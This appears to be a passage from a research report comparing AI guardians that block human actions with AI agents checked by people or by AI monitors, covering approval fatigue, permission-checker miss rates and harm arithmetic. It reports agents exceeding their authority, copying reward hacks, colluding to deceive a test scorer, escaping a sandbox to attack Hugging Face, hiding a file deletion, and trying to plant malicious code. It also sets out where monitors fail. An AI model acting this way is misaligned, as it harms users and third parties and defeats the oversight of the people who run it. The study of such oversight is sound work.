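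| GitHub's push protection | Recognisable passwords and keys | When an upload contains one | Millions of secrets blocked |
| Meta's risk score | Changes that cause serious outages | 16–26% of changes in busy periods | 52% fewer outages than a year earlier |

The systems that have most clearly worked each check for one well-defined harm. This makes it easier to set a threshold and to find out whether a block was right. People can find out fairly quickly by checking whether a jet would have hit the ground, doing a biopsy or testing whether a password works. AI Consult, by contrast, checks for almost every kind of error, and even doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained one.

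A narrow target is not enough to make a block work, though. The Philadelphia drug block targeted one pair of drugs, but that pair was only sometimes harmful, whereas a working password in public code is dangerous whatever the programmer intended.

Most of the successful systems also rarely interrupt people, but Meta's score shows that frequent blocks can be acceptable if they cause little disruption. Timing matters as well. The PRAIM alert comes after the radiologist has made a judgement, so they still have to do the thinking, but before anyone has acted on it, so they can still change the decision. Auto GCAS waits even longer, which is safe only because the escape manoeuvre is so reliable.

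### Who measured the results

Many of these results come from organisations with a stake in them. OpenAI funded the first AI Consult study and took part in the analysis, Vara employees co-wrote the PRAIM study, and Meta's staff evaluated Meta's risk score. GitHub sells security tools, and Lockheed Martin builds the F-16. Companies are also more likely to publish successes, so some guardians may have failed without anyone reporting it.

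This matters least for Auto GCAS, because when a pilot wakes up in a climbing jet, it is hard to explain the climb without the system. It matters most for Meta, whose main result compares two years, because outsiders can't check that comparison.

AI Consult has had the most independent test. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and researchers from Kenya and Britain led it, although two authors held stock options in Penda and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits. The trial's findings largely matched those of OpenAI's own study, and neither study found a clear benefit to patients.

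Other companies could copy Penda and run the guardian silently for a random half of their users. Meta, for example, could calculate the risk score for every team but block risky changes in only a random half of them, then compare outages between the two groups. In the group without blocking, Meta could also count how many of the changes it would otherwise have blocked did no harm.

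## Do people or AI checkers catch more dangerous actions by AI agents?

When coding agents propose plainly dangerous commands, AI checkers catch far more of them than people who approve commands one at a time. In the largest test, an AI checker blocked 89% of these commands and people blocked 13.6%. Checkers do much worse when an action is wrong only because the user didn't want it, since the user may never have written that down.

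### How approval fatigue sets in

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the agent used to ask its user for permission before writing to any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). When it asks about a command, it shows the command, often as a single line, and the user can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about such commands again.

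Someone who works with an agent all day may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts. Almost all of the commands are harmless, so people gradually start approving them without reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

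A high approval rate, like the override rate for drug alerts, doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the permission prompts. How often people avoid the prompts is better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Some prompts are also hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

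Repeated approval is a poor guide to what people want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that permission systems should not treat a run of approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested whether people read what they approve by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

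The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic's checker blocked 937 of the same commands.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a backup to the checker. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, the testers should have caught about 16, so the commands the checker missed were apparently harder for people too.

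People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This fits the older research on vigilance. But Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But even if programmers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, well below the checker's rate.

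A more serious gap is that Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or the checker blocked harmless commands in this experiment. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. When Anthropic measured needless blocks separately, it found few, but it used different commands and an earlier version of the checker.

Anthropic also sells the product, and customers can use it more when a checker replaces prompts. The study is large, with 1,053 people, and its design is simple enough for another organisation to repeat. Until one does, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact size of the gap.

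### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI checker.

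This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses the checker but approves each action by hand when the agent is working on production infrastructure. Mistakes there are the most likely to be serious. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works as well as the checker.

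The percentages also leave out sessions that the monitoring didn't flag. If the monitoring flagged checker sessions 2.6 times as often as manual sessions, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm per session. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

The grading model may share the checker's most common mistake, which is to read too much permission into what a user said. If so, it would record some of the checker's misses as harm the user had requested and leave them out of the 2.4%.

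### How the checker decides

Many of an agent's actions never reach the checker. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely because these actions change nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the checker.

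The checker is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, so if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

The checker works in two stages. The first gives only a yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons about each flagged action before deciding.

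| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions that the agent took for Anthropic's own employees. The second comes from 52 real cases in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

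The second stage allows about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but also about one in nine of the overreaching ones. That seems like a good tradeoff when nearly all actions are harmless. Using two stages also takes less compute, since most actions need only the quick first check.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). This doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. An earlier approval of a similar action could also mislead the checker. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

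The company acknowledged that the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command before approving it. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people usually behave rather than what they can do when they concentrate.

Anthropic made the checker the default on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started with it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most users of this agent therefore now start with an AI checker instead of permission prompts.

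### When the request is vague

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but doesn't say whose files. The agent finds a colleague's files and proposes deleting those too, using a command that looks exactly like the one the user wanted.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks of this sort. Its permission system let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the checker. Among the actions that the checker did judge, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the tasks were very different from ordinary use.

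In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

The main cause was missing information. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying, for example, that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. They had each checker judge the same actions again.

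| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

*The miss rates cover the 132 actions that broke unstated rules for the range Yang and colleagues quote overall; the rates for each checker come from their comparison of repeated decisions.*

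Both kinds of error fell at once, which changing the threshold can't achieve. Replacing the checkers' models with stronger ones didn't reliably help. The extra sentence also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with it, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

These results are close to the best that clear instructions could give, because the researchers used the answer key to write the sentences. Real users will forget some of the limits. The figures for Claude Code also rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions.

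Nobody asked people to judge the same actions. Users might do better than the checkers here because they would know which files they meant, but only if they read the prompt and it showed whose files the agent was about to delete.

### Reviewing a plan or reviewing each step

Claude Code users refuse only 3% of individual permission prompts, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People evidently exercise judgement over agents when asked questions they can answer.

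A plan describes what the agent intends to do, usually before it has done anything, and the user has to read it only once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that, of the common kinds of prompt, single-line commands give reviewers the least information, while plans and side-by-side file changes give the most. Plans also concern what to do, which people tend to decide themselves, while permission prompts concern how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

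But people may reject a plan that isn't dangerous, either because it is incomplete or because reading it has changed their minds. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are. And approving a good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out correctly. An agent can have a sensible plan to remove old test data and then delete the wrong folder.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate websites in four different ways. The agents took problematic actions less often when supervision centred on a plan, but once a problematic action was visible, people with a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping it. This supports giving people a say in the plan, though planning seems to help mainly by preventing bad actions, as the added sentences did in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

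Setting general rules in advance may not have the same benefit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions.

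Overall, the rule-setting group blocked about 40% of the overreach, while people who approved every action separately blocked 60%. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Still, people who set a rule that the agent must ask them first are putting off the decision until the moment when they are least inclined to think about it.

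### How well can people supervise an agent?

People caught a much larger share of the bad actions in Yan's study (60%) than in Anthropic's (13.6%), although Yan's participants were not programmers. They answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long run of routine ones. People can therefore catch more than 13.6% in some conditions, but real agents behave much more like the ones in Anthropic's test, because most of their actions are harmless.

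A third group in Yan's study had help from a model that let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them. Nearly half of the harmful actions a checker flags can therefore still go ahead if it only refers them to a human. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since a user might decide they want travel insurance they hadn't asked for.

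Better prompts help people more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which the danger often lies in earlier steps. For instance, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct, but the agent built the file from raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

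| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. People also took twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short ones. At 33 seconds each, answering 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, and few programmers would keep that up.

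More information can also increase people's confidence without improving their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology company as they supervised an agent that used a web browser. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant who was ordering food believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the cart, though the cart contained only two.

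The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Effort doesn't guarantee that people will catch a problem either. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects in some tasks than in others. A supervisor has to know what to check, which is hard for someone who didn't do the work.

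Supervision worked better against manipulative web pages, such as those that hide terms or preselect an expensive option. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when they were supervising an agent. They often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. This habit is useful when stopping does little harm. But they also focused on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

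### What experienced users do

Developers do more to supervise agents than answer prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results afterwards.

In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both patterns to users switching from approving each action to stepping in when something needs their attention, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*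 (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of the company's report.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". This reading has some merit. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains more work to interrupt, so a higher rate of interruptions per turn need not mean more per hour. People also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. The data don't show whether experienced users stop more dangerous actions than new ones do.

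### From checking an agent to checking a person

Every study in this section concerns an AI that acts. The 1,053-person experiment compared human supervisors with an AI checker, and the AI checker did much better. This is evidence that AI is well suited to blocking dangerous actions and that people are poorly suited to approving hundreds of actions. The experiment did not test an AI guardian, because no programmers typed the commands themselves while an AI watched for mistakes.

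Part of the result should carry over to an AI guardian that checks people's commands. A command that wipes a disk is equally recognisable whether a person or an agent wrote it, and software doesn't get tired. But the checker's biggest weakness would take a different form. When an agent proposes a force-push, the checker has to work out whether the user authorised it. A programmer who types one has plainly authorised it but may not understand what it will do, and the guardian would have no separate written request to compare it with.

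The bigger difference is the effect of needless blocks. When the checker wrongly blocks an agent, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The user gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Most wrong blocks therefore lead to little more than a retry, and the agent doesn't get irritated or try to turn the checker off. A programmer under a guardian with the same error rate would have to handle every needless block, and might well turn the guardian off.

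## When does letting the AI act produce better results?

An AI should act when it makes dangerous mistakes much less often than the person it replaces, or when an AI checker catches most of the acting AI's mistakes. Letting the AI act also has an advantage where delay does harm, because a guardian that only blocks bad actions can't step in when the person fails to act.

Suppose 500 of a company's servers have a security hole and one engineer can patch 20 a day. An AI that only blocks harmful actions might stop the engineer from wiping a server by mistake, but the last servers will still be exposed for 25 days. An AI that patches all 500 overnight may be safer even if it breaks a few, since the company can restore a broken server but can't take back stolen data.

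A guardian that gives warnings can help with omissions. In the German breast screening study, alerts led radiologists to call back women whose scans they had judged normal. But a person still has to agree with the warning and act on it.

A guardian also leaves the work at human speed. If people must do a share $h$ of a job themselves, automating the rest can make the job at most $1/h$ times as fast, a limit called Amdahl's law. If a programmer spends six hours writing a change and two hours checking it, an agent that writes the change instantly cuts the job from eight hours to two, making it four times as fast. A guardian saves only the time the programmer would have spent repairing the mistakes it blocks.

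If AI may only block harmful human actions, human skill also limits the results. Waymo's driverless cars already crash much less often than human drivers, but this rule would probably ban them from the cities where they now operate.

### The harm that gets through

If $e$ is the share of the actor's actions that would do harm, and $m$ the share of those that the checker misses, then

$$\text{residual harm} = e \times m$$

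The table is based on three assumptions: a person errs in 2% of actions, an AI errs in 1%, and a guardian misses 10% of the person's errors. The other two miss rates come from Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, one for the people and one for the AI checker.

| Arrangement | Actor's error rate | Checker's miss rate | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts, AI guardian | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
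| AI acts, human supervises | 1% | 86.4% | 0.86% |
| AI acts, AI checker | 1% | 11% | 0.11% |
| AI acts alone | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Under human supervision, the AI does four times as much harm as the guarded person, even though it errs half as often. To do no more harm than the guarded person, it could err in at most $0.20/0.864$, or about 0.23%, of its actions. A supervisor who missed only 40% of errors, like the people who approved each action in Yan's study, would raise that limit to 0.5%. With the AI checker, the limit is about 1.8%, so the AI could err nearly as often as the person and still do no more harm.

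The guardian and the AI checker have almost the same miss rate here, so which of those two designs works better depends almost entirely on whether the person or the AI makes fewer errors. The guardian beats the supervised doer mainly because people are poor supervisors, which doesn't justify having a person act when an AI checker is available.

### Shared blind spots

The multiplication works only if $m$ is the checker's miss rate on the mistakes this particular actor makes. The 11% applies to plainly dangerous commands. In the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues set, the miss rate was about 70%. If a share $w$ of an agent's errors are of the ambiguous kind,

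$$m = 0.11\,(1-w) + 0.70\,w$$

Once $w$ exceeds about 15%, an agent that errs in 1% of its actions does more harm than the guarded person.

An actor and a checker built on the same model may share even more errors. If the model wrongly classifies every folder called "old" as disposable, it could propose deleting one as the actor and approve the deletion as the checker. In the worst case, the checker misses every error and the residual harm is the full 1%.

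People and AI tend to make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the people's errors differed systematically from the models' and the two tended to cancel out.

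Older research seems to point the other way. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed when people were already better than the AI, and when the task was to create something.

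The two findings are compatible. The diagnosis study pooled answers that doctors and models had each reached independently. In many of the older experiments, a person saw the AI's advice before deciding, so they could overrule good advice or accept bad advice. Those experiments suggest that putting a person in charge of an AI that outperforms them can make the results worse, but they predate today's agents, so they can't show how good a combination would be now.

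Different blind spots also help only if people actually check the commands, and Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands its checker missed. The formula leaves out an advantage of the guardian, which is that people have usually thought about a command they write but may approve one without thinking about it.

### Mistakes that spread

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that tested reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

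Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a checker missed 11% of cheats, 4.8% of agents with a cheating neighbour would get a cheat through, compared with 0.2% of those without one. A company that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate $e$. It would also help to remove rejected work from the record that other agents can read.

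Vaid studied agents copying each other, not checkers missing agents' mistakes, but either kind of overlap can turn many small risks into one large one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in July while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Counting this as 1,200 separate mistakes would understate how serious it was, because the agents were communicating with each other.

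### Volume and severity

An agent with a lower error rate than a person can still cause more harm if it acts more often. At the rates in the table, if a guarded person takes 1,000 actions a week, two harmful ones get through. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a week under an AI checker, 11 harmful ones get through. If the agent took only 1,000, about one would. Whether the company should accept the ten additional harmful actions depends on how much the extra 9,000 actions are worth.

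The agent under an AI checker also loses its advantage once its average mistake does 1.8 times as much harm as the person's. *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, a collection of reports from users of AI agents, gives a rough picture of how severe agents' mistakes are. Of the 3,607 incidents in its *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, about 79% did negligible or minor damage, 17% did damage that was costly to repair, and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm.

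If these kinds of harm are scored at 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 units, from negligible to severe, the severe incidents account for 94% of the total harm. A checker that missed only the severe incidents would catch 96.6% of all incidents but prevent only 6% of the harm. An average miss rate can therefore be very misleading, and developers should measure misses separately for the worst outcomes.

Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI classifier assigned the severity ratings. People may also be more likely to post about a wiped database than about a misnamed file. Without a similar collection of programmers' own mistakes, we can't tell whether agents' mistakes are worse on average.

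### What a second approval costs

Residual harm also doesn't count the good actions that a check stops. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how organisations combine the judgements of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. A project needs approval at every level of a hierarchy, whereas any one decision-maker can approve it in a *polyarchy*. Suppose two people judge independently, and each approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones.

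| | Good projects that go ahead | Bad projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either can approve | 99% | 36% |

Requiring both approvals cuts harmful acceptances by 80% but nearly doubles wrongful rejections, from 10% to 19%. If 1% of 10,000 proposals are bad, the second approval stops another 16 bad proposals but also 891 good ones. The second approval is worth requiring only if a bad proposal does at least 56 times as much harm as a good one does good.

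Whether the AI blocks harmful human actions or acts under human supervision, the arrangement works like a hierarchy, in which one party proposes an action and it goes ahead only if the other doesn't object. This second approval is worthwhile for deleting a backup but not for correcting a spelling mistake, which is easy to undo. For minor, reversible actions, it may be best to let the AI act alone and fix the occasional error afterwards.

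### How often do agents cheat?

Real error rates would be more useful than the assumed 1%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

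| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Share left if a checker missed 11% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6.9% |

Only the first two models would do better than the assumed guarded person, at 0.20%. But that comparison is unreliable because a run is a whole task with many actions, and most real tasks probably offer less opportunity to cheat than these scenarios. A fair comparison would require testing people in the same scenarios.

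The figures are more useful for comparing models. The worst model cheated in about 78 times as many runs as the best, whereas replacing Anthropic's human testers with its AI checker cut misses to about an eighth, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of checker. The uncertainty is considerable, though, with Faisal giving a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A checker might also miss more than 11% of cheats, since cheating can look like ordinary work. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests. Even though the monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, the institute treats the results as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

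### Does more acting mean more output?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them. The changes also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

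AI use explains only part of the increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that using AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose how much to use the tools. Adopting the tools had a clear effect in code repositories created since 2022, but not in older ones.

Reviewers couldn't keep up. Each had about twice as many changes to review, and the company moved much of the work to AI.

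| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. This is encouraging for pairing an AI that does the work with an AI that checks it, but the measure misses security holes that nobody has found. The company was also merging roughly three times as many changes, so the number of reverted changes roughly tripled.

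More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous ones brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

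Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If the two have equal weight at some stage, the stage's output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

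where $A$ is the code arriving at that stage, $H$ is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling $A$ raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is also about the most that any amount of code can achieve. The equal weights are an assumption, but the calculation shows why a company that already has fast agents gains more by speeding up review than by generating more code. It can hire reviewers or hand the reviewing to AI as well.

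### Tool or agent

Writers on AI risk were arguing about whether AI should act long before agents could do useful work. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a research group concerned with dangerous AI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it for the user to accept or reject, whereas an agent would carry out the action it calculated to be best. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI could be extremely useful as a tool and much safer than an agent.

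A tool in this sense proposes actions, whereas a guardian only objects to them. But both leave the acting to people, so the main objection applies to both.

Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would win out over tool AIs, partly because humans slow decisions down. If a human accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, faster software can never make the firm more than twice as fast, so a rival that removes the human has a large advantage. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the human at first improved the computer's play. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the human's mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

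Second, acting makes an AI more capable. An agent can choose which data to collect, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. It can also imitate a tool by only giving answers, so in principle it should never do worse than one.

That last step assumes that the agent learns when not to act, which is where overreaching coding agents fail. Chess and trading are also favourable examples for the argument because they have clear scores and quick feedback. Even in trading, speed can be a drawback. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a firm whose automated trading went wrong, as a case where it can be hard for people to understand a fault and intervene before the losses mount.

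Gwern allowed that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow the shift to agents. So the argument predicts constant pressure towards agents, but not how soon they will take over any particular job.

### Has competition favoured doers?

Letting AI act has produced better results in software. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies make AI act for itself because it makes business sense and users want it. Employers are also pushing their staff to use AI. He et al. note that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

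Human checking is also declining, as the argument predicts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, though the gap disappears when contributors are weighted appropriately. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the share reviewed fell below 30%. It was already lower than for others in early 2024, at about 50%, so AI can explain only the later drop.

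Competition doesn't necessarily eliminate systems that block harmful human actions. In cars, for example, automatic emergency braking takes none of the driver's time, so there is little pressure to remove it. A programmer who insists on typing every command gives up far more speed than a driver who keeps emergency braking.

The spread of agents also doesn't prove that they produce better results. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several large app stores but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to attract users. Either way, a company that rewards engineers for merged pull requests will favour agents before it knows whether its customers are better off.

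## Which design is safer if the AI itself has the wrong goals?

If the AI has the wrong goals, a guardian is safer than a supervised doer because the guardian can only allow or block what people propose. This advantage shrinks as people depend more on the guardian and as its veto covers more of what they do.

The AI errors in the earlier comparisons were mostly unintentional. An AI with the wrong goals may cause harm on purpose, or because the harm helps it finish a task, and it may do so when nobody is likely to notice.

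### What a veto rules out

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AI agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical report, which says the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

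A guardian that could only answer "allow" or "block" could not have opened the account or written the code. A person would have had to propose the attack first.

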